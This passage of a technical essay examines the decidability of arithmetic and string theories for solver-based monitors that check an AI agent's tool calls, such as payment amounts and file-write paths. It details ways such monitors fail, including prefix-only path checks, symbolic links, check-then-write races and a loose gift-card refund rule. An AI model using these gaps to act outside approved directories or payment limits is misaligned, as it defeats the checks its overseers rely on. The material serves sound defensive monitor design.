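In symbols, the question is when ∃a (100a = 85t) is true. Quantifier elimination answers it by finding an equivalent formula without the ∃. For example, Geatti and colleagues express "x is even" as ∃y (x = y + y), which over the integers is equivalent to "2 divides x". Dividing both sides of the payment equation by 5 gives 20a = 17t. Since 17 and 20 have no common factor, a whole number a exists exactly when 20 divides t. The rule would therefore block the payment for 19 out of every 20 totals, including 19.99.

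Over the rationals, both formulas are true for every value, because x/2 and 0.85t are always rational. A solver that treated cents as rationals would not detect the mistake.

A procedure that eliminates one ∃ can decide any formula of the theory whose variables all have quantifiers. It removes the quantifiers from the innermost outwards, first rewriting each "for every" as "there is no counterexample". This leaves only statements about particular numbers, such as 3 < 5.

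**Linear integer arithmetic** is also called Presburger arithmetic, because Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that this method works for the integers with addition and order. Its formulas may multiply a variable by a constant, since 3x is x + x + x. As the example shows, the elimination also needs statements about divisibility.

In the worst case, the best known elimination algorithm takes triply exponential time, with a bound of the form 2^(2^(2^n)) for a formula of size n (Benedikt and Chistikov, 2023, *The complexity of Presburger arithmetic with power or powers*). *On Presburger arithmetic extended with non-unary counting quantifiers* (2022) gives a doubly exponential bound on the memory needed.

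Much of the computing time comes from alternation, the switching between "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) reports that a fixed limit on the number of switches removes roughly one exponential from that time. Questions about payment rules need few switches. "Can any payment satisfy this rule?" has none, and "Does every total allow some payment?" has one. In *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (2024), Haase, Krishna and colleagues eliminate a block of ∃ quantifiers in singly exponential time, where earlier procedures took doubly exponential time. Deciding whether a formula with only ∃ quantifiers is true is NP-complete, so a solver can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

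**Linear rational arithmetic.** If a formula only joins linear equations and inequalities with "and", an algorithm can find a solution over the rationals in polynomial time, whereas the same problem over the integers is NP-complete. Allowing "or" makes the rational problem NP-complete too, and with arbitrary quantifiers the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Microsoft's guide to its SMT solver Z3 describes a version of the simplex method for linear constraints on reals. For integers, Z3 adds techniques from integer programming, such as cuts, which are extra inequalities that exclude fractional solutions.

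**Nonlinear real arithmetic.** Alfred Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, again by quantifier elimination. For example, ∃x (x · x = y) is equivalent to y ≥ 0. The standard algorithm, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Formulas with only ∃ quantifiers can be decided in polynomial memory, and therefore in exponential time.

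Treating amounts in cents as real numbers can show that a formula is unsatisfiable, because if no real numbers satisfy it, no whole numbers do either. It can't show that a formula is satisfiable, because the real solutions may all be irrational. For example, a loan that doubles in two years at a constant annual rate ρ satisfies (1 + ρ)² = 2. The positive solution is ρ = √2 − 1, about 41.4%, which no tool can return exactly as a fraction or a decimal number.

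**Nonlinear integer arithmetic.** In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no such method exists. Sun (2026), in *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the integers*, showed that the problem is undecidable even for equations with ten unknowns. It is decidable for equations with one unknown, because the coefficients limit how large a solution can be and a program can try every candidate.

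With more unknowns, a program can still try all combinations in turn and will eventually find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, so a practical solver stops without an answer at some point.

**Nonlinear rational arithmetic.** Arithmetic over exact rationals with arbitrary quantifiers is also undecidable, because it can define the integers, as Robinson showed in 1949. In 2026, OpenAI settled an open question by proving that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution. Sun (2026), in *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns*, later proved that a single polynomial equation with 26 rational unknowns can express "x is an integer", down from 221 in the first such result. Such an equation makes it possible to restate questions about integer solutions as questions about rational solutions. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026),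 in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, offer a shorter route to a definition of this kind, but it depends on unproved conjectures.

| Theory | Formulas with only ∃ | Any quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear integer | NP-complete | Decidable, triply exponential time |
| Linear rational | NP-complete | Decidable, doubly exponential time |
| Nonlinear real | Decidable in polynomial memory | Decidable, doubly exponential time |
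| Nonlinear rational | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Nonlinear integer | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The times in the table are worst-case upper bounds. A rule about one payment has few variables, and a solver normally handles it in a fraction of a second.

### Rate times total

The discount formula can belong to different rows of this table, depending on what information the solver has. If each customer has a discount rate of ρ per cent, the rounding condition becomes 100r ≤ ρt + 50 < 100r + 100.

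If the agent has already read both the rate ρ and the total t, ρt is a plain calculation, such as 15 × 1999. If the rate is fixed at 15 but the total is unknown, the product is 15t, and the formula is linear. If both are unknown, as when a company checks the rule before the agent starts, ρt is a product of two variables, and the formula is nonlinear.

Felli and colleagues restrict their rules to linear constraints, which can still express many percentage comparisons. For instance, their rule for suspicious bids in an auction checks for a price increase of at least 20%, written as p' ≥ 1.2 · p. For prices in whole cents, this is equivalent to 5p' ≥ 6p. Being able to write such a comparison does not guarantee that a monitor can still give early verdicts when a rule repeats it at every step.

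Agent-C's language includes `*`, so a rule can multiply two unknowns, and the solver is then not guaranteed to return an answer. If percentage rates are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the solver can try each one separately, which replaces one nonlinear formula with 101 decidable linear formulas. The same method works for price times quantity if the company sets a maximum quantity. If neither number has a limit, there are infinitely many cases to try.

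### Division in SMT-LIB

Instead of the two inequalities, a rule could define the rounded discount as (15t + 50) divided by 100, without the remainder. Programming languages disagree about what this means for negative numbers. SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, has its own definition, which Tinelli (2010) gives in *Ints*. For a divisor n other than zero, dividing m by n gives the quotient q and remainder r for which

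m = n · q + r and 0 ≤ r ≤ |n| − 1

The remainder is therefore never negative. This is Euclidean division. Python rounds the quotient down, and C, Java and Rust round it towards zero.

| Division | SMT-LIB | Python | C, Java, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 2 | 3, remainder 1 | 3, remainder 1 | 3, remainder 1 |
| −7 by 2 | −4, remainder 1 | −4, remainder 1 | −3, remainder −1 |
| 7 by −2 | −3, remainder 1 | −4, remainder −1 | −3, remainder 1 |
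| −7 by −2 | 4, remainder 1 | 3, remainder −1 | 3, remainder −1 |

SMT-LIB, Python and Java give the same result when both numbers are positive, so they differ only on refunds and credit notes. For a truncated 15% discount on a credit note for −19.99, the calculation in cents is −29985 divided by 100. SMT-LIB and Python give −300, and Java gives −299. If a company checks its rule with a solver and makes its payments with a Java program, the results will differ by one cent. The inequalities avoid this because they mean the same in every language.

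Division by zero is more dangerous. Python and Java stop integer division by zero with an error. In SMT-LIB, division always has a result, but the standard leaves that result unspecified when the divisor is zero, so the solver may use any value. Suppose a rule sets the price per item to the total divided by the number of items, and someone asks whether an invoice for 19.99 could lead to a price of 50.00 per item. The solver can set the number of items to zero, use 5000 as the result of 1999 divided by 0, and return "satisfiable". Adding a condition to the rule that the number of items must be greater than zero prevents this. Another fix, which Microsoft suggests to Z3 users, is to wrap each division in an if-then-else that returns a value of their choice when the divisor is zero.

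Other systems define a result for division by zero. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, sets x / 0 to 0 but otherwise follows SMT-LIB's Euclidean definition of integer division, according to LeanSearch. SMT-LIB itself defines a result for fixed-width integers. Unsigned division by zero gives a number whose binary digits are all ones, according to smt.st's *div by 0*. In 32 bits that is 4,294,967,295, or almost 43 million dollars if the amount is in cents.

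Tarski's decidability result for real arithmetic no longer applies when the solver is free to choose a value for x/0. Jovanović (2026), in *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable*, adds two conditions on real numbers: x/0 must be 0 for every x from 0 up to but not including 1, and must increase by 1 whenever x does. Then x/0 must equal x rounded down to a whole number, so x/0 = x holds exactly when x is an integer. This makes it possible to express nonlinear integer arithmetic, which is undecidable. The construction needs quantifiers and a divisor that can be zero. Division by a constant such as 100 therefore doesn't cause the problem, and a rule about reals can avoid any other division by replacing a = t/n with a · n = t and n ≠ 0.

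## Relations between file paths and other strings

One file can have many paths. For example, "/home/ana/slides/../reports/q3.txt" leads to the same file as "/home/ana/reports/q3.txt", since ".." means the parent directory. If a rule allows only the second path, a monitor that compares the raw strings would block the first.

### When a path lies inside a directory

A path consists of components, which are names separated by slashes. The components of `/home/ana/reports` are `home`, `ana` and `reports`. A path q lies inside a directory p if q's components start with all of p's components, in the same order, followed by at least one more.

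A test that compares characters instead of path components would also accept files in the neighbouring folder "/home/ana/reports-old". OSV's advisory *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) describes this flaw in a reference file-system server for the Model Context Protocol, where it could let an agent reach files outside its allowed directories.

A correct test first makes both paths absolute. If the agent asks to write "2026/q3.txt", the tool adds its own working directory to the front, so the monitor has to add that same directory rather than its own. The monitor also has to treat "~" as the tool does, because a command shell replaces it with the user's home directory, but the file system treats it as an ordinary name.

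The monitor then normalises the paths. It reads the components of each path from left to right and builds a list. It skips empty components and ".", removes the last entry when it reaches "..", and adds every other component to the end. For "/home/ana/reports/../../../etc/passwd", the list grows to three entries, shrinks to none and ends as `etc`, `passwd`. If the tool decodes web-style escapes, in which "%2e%2e" stands for "..", the monitor must decode them before it normalises the path.

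The program can then compare the two lists, or it can check that the string q begins with p followed by a slash. The string check fails if p is the root directory "/", because p followed by a slash is then "//", and no normalised path begins with that. Confirming the root would therefore allow nothing. To avoid this, the program should add the slash only if p doesn't already end with one.

With "/home/ana/reports" as the confirmed directory, the three tests give these results:

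| Path | Begins with p | Begins with p and a slash | Normalised, then begins with p and a slash |
|---|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/reports/2026/q3.txt | yes | yes | yes |
| /home/ana/reports-old/a.txt | yes | no | no |
| /home/ana/reports/../../../etc/passwd | yes | yes | no |
| /home/ana/slides/../reports/q3.txt | no | no | yes |

The rule's author also has to decide whether a directory counts as inside itself. This hardly matters for `write_file`, because a program can't write text to a directory. The directory should count for a tool that lists files, but probably not for one that deletes things, since someone who confirms a folder for reports doesn't expect the agent to remove the folder.

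### What the path doesn't reveal

Even a perfect comparison of normalised paths can allow a write outside the confirmed directory, because a path can contain a symbolic link, which is a directory entry that redirects to another path. If "/home/ana/reports/shared" is a link to "/srv/shared", the path "/home/ana/reports/shared/q3.txt" lies inside the confirmed directory, but a write to it changes a file in "/srv/shared".

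Links can also make normalisation give the wrong answer. The path "/home/ana/reports/shared/../q3.txt" normalises to "/home/ana/reports/q3.txt". But a Unix system follows the link "shared" before it applies the "..", and reaches "/srv/q3.txt".

No formula over the path strings can detect a symbolic link, because the link is a fact about the disk. The monitor has to use the operating system to resolve the links in both paths before it compares them. For a new file, it can resolve the parent directory and then add the file's name. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes a separate flaw in the reference file-system server, in which symbolic links inside an allowed directory could give access to other files. Hard links are more difficult to detect, because they are two equal names for one file. Neither name redirects to the other, so resolving links doesn't reveal the second name.

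Whether letter case matters in a path depends on the file system. Windows and macOS normally treat "Reports" and "reports" as the same name, and Linux normally treats them as different. On a Mac, a case-sensitive test wrongly blocks a write to "/home/ana/Reports/q3.txt" when Ana has confirmed "/home/ana/reports". It can also wrongly allow that write if Ana confirms "/home/ana" and then withdraws "/home/ana/reports", because the file is in the withdrawn directory. On Linux, a test that ignores case treats different folders as the same, so a confirmation of "reports" also covers "Reports".

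Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical on a screen. Apple's current file system treats them as the same name, while most Linux file systems treat them as different. A formula can handle differences in case and in how accents are encoded if a program first converts both paths to a common form. But the right conversion depends on the file system, and a path doesn't show which file system it is on.

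Finally, the disk can change between the check and the write. The monitor might find that "/home/ana/reports/shared" is an ordinary directory and allow the call, but another process could then replace the directory with a link to "/etc" before the tool opens the file. The path string stays the same, so neither a formula nor an earlier resolution of links can detect the change, and the tool itself has to guard against it. On Linux, for instance, the tool can open the confirmed directory once and call `openat2` with an option that refuses any path leading out of it.

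### The gift-card test

Identifiers can cause trouble as well, as with the loose test `contains(payment, "gift_card")` in the refund rule of Kamath and colleagues.

In one of their scenarios, a customer who paid by credit card asks for the refund to go to `paypal_9497703`. The rule blocks this because the identifier isn't the original payment method and doesn't contain "gift_card". But a gift card must also exist and belong to the customer. The rule checks neither condition, so it accepts a stranger's card and would even accept `not_a_gift_card`. Unless the refund tool does its own check, a dishonest customer could send the money to an accomplice's gift card.

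A regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, can make the test stricter. If the shop's gift cards have identifiers such as `gift_card_1234567`, the rule could require the whole identifier to match `gift_card_[0-9]+`, meaning "gift_card_" followed by one or more digits. This excludes `not_a_gift_card` but still accepts made-up numbers and other people's cards, because the spelling of an identifier doesn't show who owns the card.

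The rule therefore needs data from the customer's account. The shop's developers could add a state query, here called `owns_gift_card`, that looks for exactly this identifier among the gift cards of the customer who placed the order:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true ∨
state(owns_gift_card(order_id, payment)) == true
```

Without a new query, the rule could look for the identifier in the result of an earlier call that fetched the account. The test `contains(output(f), payment)` would also be loose. If the account holds `gift_card_1234567`, then `gift_card_12` passes, and so does the empty string, because every string contains it. If the result is in JSON, the rule can search for the identifier together with the quotation marks that JSON puts around strings. It also has to exclude identifiers that contain quotation marks, and check that the payment method is a gift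 card.

### The theory of strings

SMT-LIB defines a theory of strings, just as it defines integer arithmetic. These are the operations that rules about tool calls are most likely to need:

| Operation | SMT-LIB name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | `str.++` | "/home" and "/ana" give "/home/ana" |
| Length | `str.len` | "/home" has length 5 |
| Prefix | `str.prefixof` | "/home" is a prefix of "/home/ana" |
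| Contains | `str.contains` | "/home/ana" contains "ana" |
| Regular expression | `str.in_re` | "q3.txt" matches `q[1-4]\.txt` |
| Replacement | `str.replace_all` | replacing "a" with "o" in "/ana" gives "/ono" |
| Conversion to a number | `str.to_int` | "0042" gives 42 |

The string-to-integer conversion accepts only digits and returns −1 for anything else, including "1240.00". A rule that converts two invoice totals in this form and checks that they are equal will accept any pair, because both totals convert to −1.

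Concatenation and ∃ are enough to express the prefix and contains relations. The string p is a prefix of q if ∃s (q = p · s), and q contains p if ∃u ∃v (q = u · p · v). If p is not a prefix of q, then either q is shorter than p or the two strings differ at some position, and a solver can search for that position. To show that q does not contain p, however, the solver has to rule out every position at which p could start, which requires ∀ rather than ∃.

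When p is a known string such as "/private/", a regular expression can express that a path does not contain p. The general case remained open until *Negated String Containment is Decidable (Technical Report)* (2025) showed that it is decidable for unknown strings restricted by regular expressions. *A Uniform Framework for Handling Position Constraints in String Solving (Technical Report)* (2025) describes a practical method that translates the problem into linear integer arithmetic with a universal quantifier over positions.

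### Equations between strings

A word equation states that two strings are equal, where each side may contain unknowns. Day, Ganesh and colleagues (2018), in *The Satisfiability of Extended Word Equations*, give the example

x · "ab" · y = "a" · x · y · "b"

This is true whenever x consists only of a's and y only of b's, and both may be empty.

A search through all possible values for a solution to a word equation may never end, as with polynomial equations. Andrei Markov translated word equations into polynomial equations, hoping to show that word equations are undecidable, which would also have answered Hilbert's question about polynomials. But Gennady Makanin proved in 1977 that word equations are decidable, seven years after Matiyasevich had answered Hilbert's question another way.

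A simple case shows how a program can rule out infinitely many strings. Take the equation x · "a" = "b" · x. Either x is empty or it begins with "b", because the right side does. If x is empty, the equation says "a" = "b", which is false. Otherwise x is "b" followed by some shorter string, and the program can replace x with "b" · x, where x now stands for the shorter string:

"b" · x · "a" = "b" · "b" · x

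Removing the first "b" from each side leaves the original equation, x · "a" = "b" · x. The program has explored every option and only returned to where it started, so there is no solution.

These replacements are called Nielsen transformations. An equation is quadratic if each unknown occurs at most twice. The replacements never make a quadratic equation longer, so they lead to a finite number of equations. If an unknown occurs more than twice, the equations can grow, and Makanin's proof needs a much more complicated argument.

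Wojciech Plandowski later showed that an algorithm can solve any word equation in polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. Artur Jeż reduced the memory to linear with a nondeterministic algorithm. The problem is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is in NP, even for quadratic equations.

Yonemoto (2026), in *Quadratic Word Equations with a Linear Side*, settled part of this question. The result covers quadratic equations in which no unknown occurs twice on one of the two sides. For example, suppose that every text file must have the same name as its folder, and someone asks whether such a file could lie inside a folder called `archive`:

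p · "/" · n · "/" · n · ".txt" = r · "/archive/" · t

The name n occurs twice on the left, and nothing occurs twice on the right. One solution is the path "/archive/archive.txt", with n = "archive" and p and r empty. Yonemoto proved that if an equation of this kind with N symbols has a solution, some sequence of Nielsen transformations reaches it in a number of steps at most proportional to N¹². A program can check such a sequence in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete.

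The archive example must also require that n contain no slash, or n could stand for several folders at once. A regular expression can state this requirement. Klaus Schulz extended Makanin's result to equations whose unknowns must match regular expressions, according to *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025), so the problem remains decidable.

Some checks on paths need patterns more powerful than regular expressions. One example is checking that a relative path never climbs out of the directory where it starts. At every point, such a path has had at least as many names as ".." components. A regular expression can't check this for paths of unlimited depth, because it can't keep an unlimited count. If each component counts as one symbol, these paths form a visibly pushdown language, in which each symbol determines whether the count goes up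 or down. *Visibly Pushdown Languages in Groups* (2026) reports that word equations are undecidable when their unknowns can be required to belong to arbitrary visibly pushdown languages. The path check may be easier than the general case, but a monitor can avoid the question by normalising paths in ordinary code before it passes them to a solver.

### Adding length, numbers and replacement

Rules about strings often restrict length, for example by limiting paths to 4,096 bytes or requiring two identifiers to be equally long. Nobody knows whether word equations remain decidable when formulas also include linear arithmetic on the lengths of the unknowns. *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (Ciobanu, Gray and Levine, 2026) still describes this as a major open question. A proof of undecidability would also give a new proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable,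 because Matiyasevich translated these formulas into polynomial equations in 1968.

If every string has a maximum length, the question is decidable because there are only finitely many strings to try, though in practice there are far too many. Knowing the exact lengths helps more. Yonemoto cites a 1999 linear-time algorithm by Robson and Diekert for a single quadratic equation when the length of every unknown is known. Day and colleagues proved that the question is decidable with arbitrary linear length conditions for a narrow class of equations, in which every unknown occurs exactly once on each side and in the same order.

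Adding conversion between strings and numbers makes the problem undecidable. Day and colleagues derive this from an older theorem by Büchi and Senger, which says that no algorithm can decide formulas with ∃, addition and the relation p = x · 2^y. Strings can express that relation because adding a zero to the end of a binary number doubles it. For x = 5 and y = 3:

1. Convert 5 to the binary string "101".
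2. Find a string z of length 3 for which "0" · z = z · "0". This equation forces z to consist only of zeros, so z is "000".
3. Join the strings to get "101000", and convert it back to a number. The result is 40, which is 5 · 2³.

An algorithm that could decide formulas with concatenation, length and conversion could therefore also decide the formulas of Büchi and Senger, which is impossible. *A Survey on String Constraint Solving* (2020) reports that the theory remains undecidable without equations between strings if it has regular expressions, since the pattern `0*` can replace the equation in the second step by forcing z to consist of zeros.

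If an ordinary program extracts the total from the invoice before the solver checks the invoice rule, the solver needs only linear arithmetic. Agent-C stores each tool result as a string, so extracting the total inside the rule would require adding a conversion function to its language, and the rule would then combine concatenation, length and conversion.

Rules that compare character counts may also be undecidable. The depth of a normalised path, other than the root, is its number of slashes, so "q is as deep as p" means that p and q contain the same number of slashes. A regular expression is enough to check a fixed limit, such as at most five levels. Day and colleagues leave open whether word equations are decidable when combined with this comparison between two unknown strings. The problem becomes undecidable if formulas can also require two strings to have the same length, or can compare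 the counts of a second character.

Whether rules that replace text are decidable depends on which strings are fixed. *What Is Decidable about String Constraints with the ReplaceAll Function* (2017) describes a class of formulas that remains decidable, even with length conditions, if both the text to find and the text to insert are fixed. If the text to insert is unknown, formulas with length conditions can express multiplication. For example, if x consists of three a's and y has four characters, replacing every "a" in x with y gives a string of 3 · 4 = 12 characters. Such formulas can express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, so they are undecidable.

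Quantifiers cause problems much sooner for strings than for linear arithmetic. Willard Quine showed in 1946 that concatenation with arbitrary quantifiers is undecidable. *Undecidability of a Theory of Strings, Linear Arithmetic over Length* (2016) credits Durnev and Marchenkov with showing that a single switch from "for every" to "there is" is enough to cause undecidability. So no algorithm can answer every question of the form "For every path that the first rule allows, is there a backup path that the second rule allows?"

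| Formulas with concatenation and | Status |
|---|---|
| only ∃ | Decidable in polynomial memory, NP-hard |
| ∃ and regular expressions | Decidable |
| ∃ and linear arithmetic on lengths | Open |
| ∃, lengths and conversion to numbers | Undecidable |
| ∃ and counts of two different characters | Undecidable |
| ∃ and unrestricted replace-all | Undecidable |
| "for every" followed by ∃ | Undecidable |

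### What string solvers handle well

Solvers handle this by targeting restricted classes of formulas, called fragments, that cover most practical questions. In the straight-line fragment, each new string comes from earlier ones by a known operation, as in a program without loops. The chain-free fragment restricts how unknowns may recur, roughly by forbidding circular dependencies between equations. *The Power of Regular Constraint Propagation (Technical Report)* (2025) notes that the solver OSTRICH always finds an answer in the straight-line fragment, including for formulas with replace-all. Z3-Noodler, a version of Z3 with a different string solver, always finds an answer in the chain-free fragment for the functions it supports, which at that time did not include replace-all.

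Z3-Noodler keeps a regular expression for each unknown and narrows these expressions until both sides of an equation match. Suppose q = p · "/" · s, where q must begin with "/home" and p is either "/home" or "/etc". Since q cannot begin with "/etc/", the solver narrows p to "/home" and requires q to begin with "/home/". Both sides now describe the same strings, so the solver can stop.

The main string division of the 2024 SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, had 32,659 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. SMT-COMP's *QF_Strings (Single Query Track)* (2024) shows that Z3-Noodler solved 32,195 of them (98.6%) and the general-purpose solver cvc5 solved 30,457 (93.3%). The recorded processor time was about 8 hours for Z3-Noodler and 229 hours for cvc5.

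Solvers can still differ sharply on individual problems. One problem from the 2025 competition, listed in the SMT-LIB catalogue, combines concatenation, a contains test, regular expressions and a negation. Z3-Noodler showed in under half a second that the problem has no solution, while cvc5 and OSTRICH ran out of time. Another problem in the catalogue uses replace-all six times. Z3-Noodler returned "unknown" after 0.3 seconds, and only a variant called Z3-Noodler-Mocha solved it.

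The directory rule is much easier than these problems while the agent is running, because the directories Ana has confirmed and withdrawn are already known. If Ana has confirmed "/home/ana" and then withdrawn "/home/ana/reports", the rule allows a normalised path q exactly when q matches `/home/ana/.+` but not `/home/ana/reports/.+`, where `.+` stands for one or more characters. Only q is unknown, and both conditions use regular expressions, so a solver can always decide whether any permitted path remains for the agent's next write.

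## Checking each call against the calls already made

When an agent proposes a payment, the monitor has already recorded the total and the discount, and the call contains the amount. Because all the values are known, the monitor only has to calculate whether the rule holds, even if the rule belongs to an undecidable theory. The hard part is storing the right earlier values and finding them quickly among thousands.

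### One payment, step by step

MonPoly, a monitor that began at ETH Zurich, checks rules in a temporal logic with variables and quantifiers, like the rules above, and also lets authors put time limits on the temporal operators. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that it reads a signature file with the type of each argument, a formula and a log of events. The formula describes a violation, so the author negates the rule and leaves out the outer G and ∀. With amounts in cents, the invoice rule becomes:

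```
pay(x, a) AND NOT (EXISTS t, d.
  (((NOT (EXISTS u, v. read_invoice(x, u, v))) SINCE read_invoice(x, t, d))
   AND a = t - d))
```

The SINCE part picks out the latest reading, and MonPoly keeps its current answers in a table. When the supplier revises the invoice, the table changes like this:

| Position | Call | Stored readings after the call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_invoice` | (INV-204, 124000, 18600) |
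| 1 | `approve_invoice` | (INV-204, 124000, 18600) |
| 2 | `read_invoice` | (INV-204, 110000, 18600) |
| 3 | `pay`, amount 105400 | (INV-204, 110000, 18600) |

At position 2, MonPoly deletes the old row for INV-204 and adds the new one. At position 3, it evaluates the formula from the inside out. It first subtracts the discount from the total in every stored row, which gives a table of permitted payments with the single row (INV-204, 91400). It then applies an anti-join, which keeps the rows of one table that have no match in another. The agent's payment, (INV-204, 105400), has no match among the permitted payments, so MonPoly reports it as a violation.

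With 10,000 invoices in the table, MonPoly would do 10,000 subtractions to check one payment. Basin and colleagues advise writing formulas that keep such intermediate tables small. Here the rule's author can repeat `pay(x, a)` inside the brackets, next to the SINCE part. MonPoly then matches the payment to the readings by invoice number (a join), which leaves only one subtraction.

### Why the arithmetic runs one way

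A total of 1,100.00 and a discount of 186.00 give exactly one payment, 914.00. But infinitely many other pairs give the same payment, such as a total of 914.00 with no discount or 914.01 with a discount of 0.01, so no finite table can hold them all.

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, therefore evaluate a function only after its variables have values, as the programming language Prolog does. They give these examples, where p and q are events:

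| Formula | Accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| p(x, y) ∧ z = x + y | yes | each pair x, y gives one z |
| q(x) ∧ x < y | no | infinitely many y are larger than x |
| q(x) ∧ x = y · y | no | the monitor would have to solve an equation for y |

The last formula has at most two solutions for each x, but MonPoly only evaluates expressions and doesn't solve equations, so the form of an equation can matter. If only the total t and the discount d have values, the monitor can evaluate a = t − d but not a + d = t. Once the payment supplies a value for a, the monitor can test either version.

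A missing quantifier can also make a rule impossible to monitor. Without `EXISTS t, d` in the invoice formula, a violation would consist of a payment with any total and discount that don't fit it, and there are infinitely many such combinations. MonPoly's `-check` option reports such a formula before monitoring starts and identifies the part responsible. VeriMon, a monitor for the same logic with a computer-checked proof of correctness, has similar restrictions.

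Strings differ from numbers in one respect. A path has finitely many ancestors, so a program can list every directory that contains a given file, but it can't list every file that a directory might contain. This causes a problem for the corrected directory rule, which puts "inside" under the "since" operator. When Ana confirms a directory, the agent hasn't yet named a file, so a monitor that stores answers in tables would have to list every path inside that directory.

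EnfGuard, a newer tool from ETH Zurich and the University of Copenhagen, stores its answers in decision trees instead. A node can contain a function call such as inside(q, p), which EnfGuard evaluates once q has a value. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) still allows computation in only one direction, from a function's arguments to its result. EnfGuard could monitor "after reading t and d, the agent pays t − d within 30 days", because the reading supplies both numbers. It couldn't monitor "whenever the agent pays t − d, it has read t and d", because the payment supplies only the difference. EnfGuard should be able to monitor the directory rule as written, since q is an argument of `write_file`.

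If the monitor has tables, a rule's author can compare the positions of events in the trace. The agent may write a file if, among all the directories containing it, the last confirmation came after the last withdrawal. MonPoly's built-in predicate `tp(i)` supplies the positions.

*From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) avoids infinite answers by restricting quantified variables to values that occur at the current position. Functions and other computable relations then always have known inputs. However, a rule can't cover values that appear in no event.

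### What the monitors can calculate

MonPoly 1.1.7 (2017) supports addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and remainder on numbers but has no string functions, so it can't test whether a path begins with a given directory. A handler like PyDejaVu's, which lists the directories above each file, would make this test possible.

*A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, 2020) added arithmetic and comparisons to VeriMon. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues, 2023), which surveys the family of tools, also describes matching strings against regular expressions. This works well for a directory known in advance, with a pattern such as `/home/ana/reports/.+`.

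EnfGuard has arithmetic and string concatenation, and it can call functions that the author writes in Python. An author could write `inside` this way, but has to make sure that it always finishes. EnfGuard's predecessor, which Hublet and colleagues presented a year earlier in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, allows only variables and constants where EnfGuard allows calculations.

Rule writers need to be careful with types in all these tools. MonPoly and VeriMon support floating-point numbers, so amounts should again be in cents. VeriMon compares strings alphabetically, which puts "1054" before "186". Its formal definition also ranks every integer below every floating-point number, so 1240 < 186.0 is true. A rule that compares the two types should convert one first.

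MonPoly can also add up values from many calls, which instalments require. Suppose an agent owes 1,054.00 and pays 600.00 twice. This formula calculates the sum for each invoice:

```
s <- SUM a; x ONCE (pay(x, a) AND tp(i))
```

The part `tp(i)` is essential because MonPoly treats its tables as sets. Without the position, the two payments would be the same row, the sum would be 600.00, and the overpayment would go undetected. With the position, the sum is 1,200.00.

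### What it costs to find a match

The original invoice rule is quick to check because the payment and the reading share an invoice number. The monitor can keep the readings in a hash table, which finds an entry by its exact value in a time that hardly depends on how many invoices there are.

Suppose the calls don't include an invoice number, and the agent has fetched 1,000 totals and 1,000 discounts separately. A payment is correct if it equals some total minus some discount. The monitor can check this by adding each discount to the payment and looking up the sum in a hash table of totals. This takes 1,000 lookups, whereas trying every combination of total and discount would take a million subtractions.

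In MonPoly, the author can choose between these methods by writing the formula differently:

```
(pay(a) AND (ONCE total(t)) AND (ONCE discount(d))) AND a = t - d
(pay(a) AND (ONCE discount(d)) AND t = a + d) AND (ONCE total(t))
```

The first version builds a table with a million rows and then tests each row. The second builds 1,000 rows, calculates t in each, and joins them with the totals on that value. VeriMon has a faster algorithm for joining several tables at once, but it relies on shared values, and the tables in the first version share none.

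Storing all million differences in advance would reduce the check to a single lookup. However, each new discount would then add 1,000 entries.

A missing invoice number makes the rule weak as well as slow. If the totals are spread evenly over the million possible amounts from 0.01 to 10,000.00, each of the 1,000 lookups for a wrong payment has about a one in a thousand chance of matching a total by accident. There is about a 63% chance that at least one will match, so the rule would accept most wrong payments.

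Inequalities need an ordered index, such as a sorted list or a balanced search tree. Suppose a payment must not exceed some limit that a manager has approved. The payment rarely equals a limit exactly, so looking it up in a hash table would usually miss the limits that allow it. An ordered index finds the smallest limit that is at least as large as the payment, which takes about ten comparisons with 1,000 limits. If the monitor has to list every suitable limit, the time also grows with the number of matches.

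To check containment, the monitor looks up each ancestor of the path. The file "/home/ana/reports/2026/q3.txt" has five, including the root, so five lookups are enough however many directories Ana has confirmed. If she can also withdraw directories, the monitor stores the positions of each directory's last confirmation and last withdrawal. It then compares the latest confirmation among the five ancestors with the latest withdrawal among them.

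| Relation | Stored values | Work for one call |
|---|---|---|
| Same invoice number, then a = t − d | 1,000 readings | 1 lookup, 1 subtraction |
| a = t − d without an invoice number | 1,000 totals, 1,000 discounts | 1,000 additions and lookups |
| a ≤ some approved limit | 1,000 limits | about 10 comparisons |
| q lies inside a confirmed directory | 1,000 directories | 1 lookup per ancestor of q |

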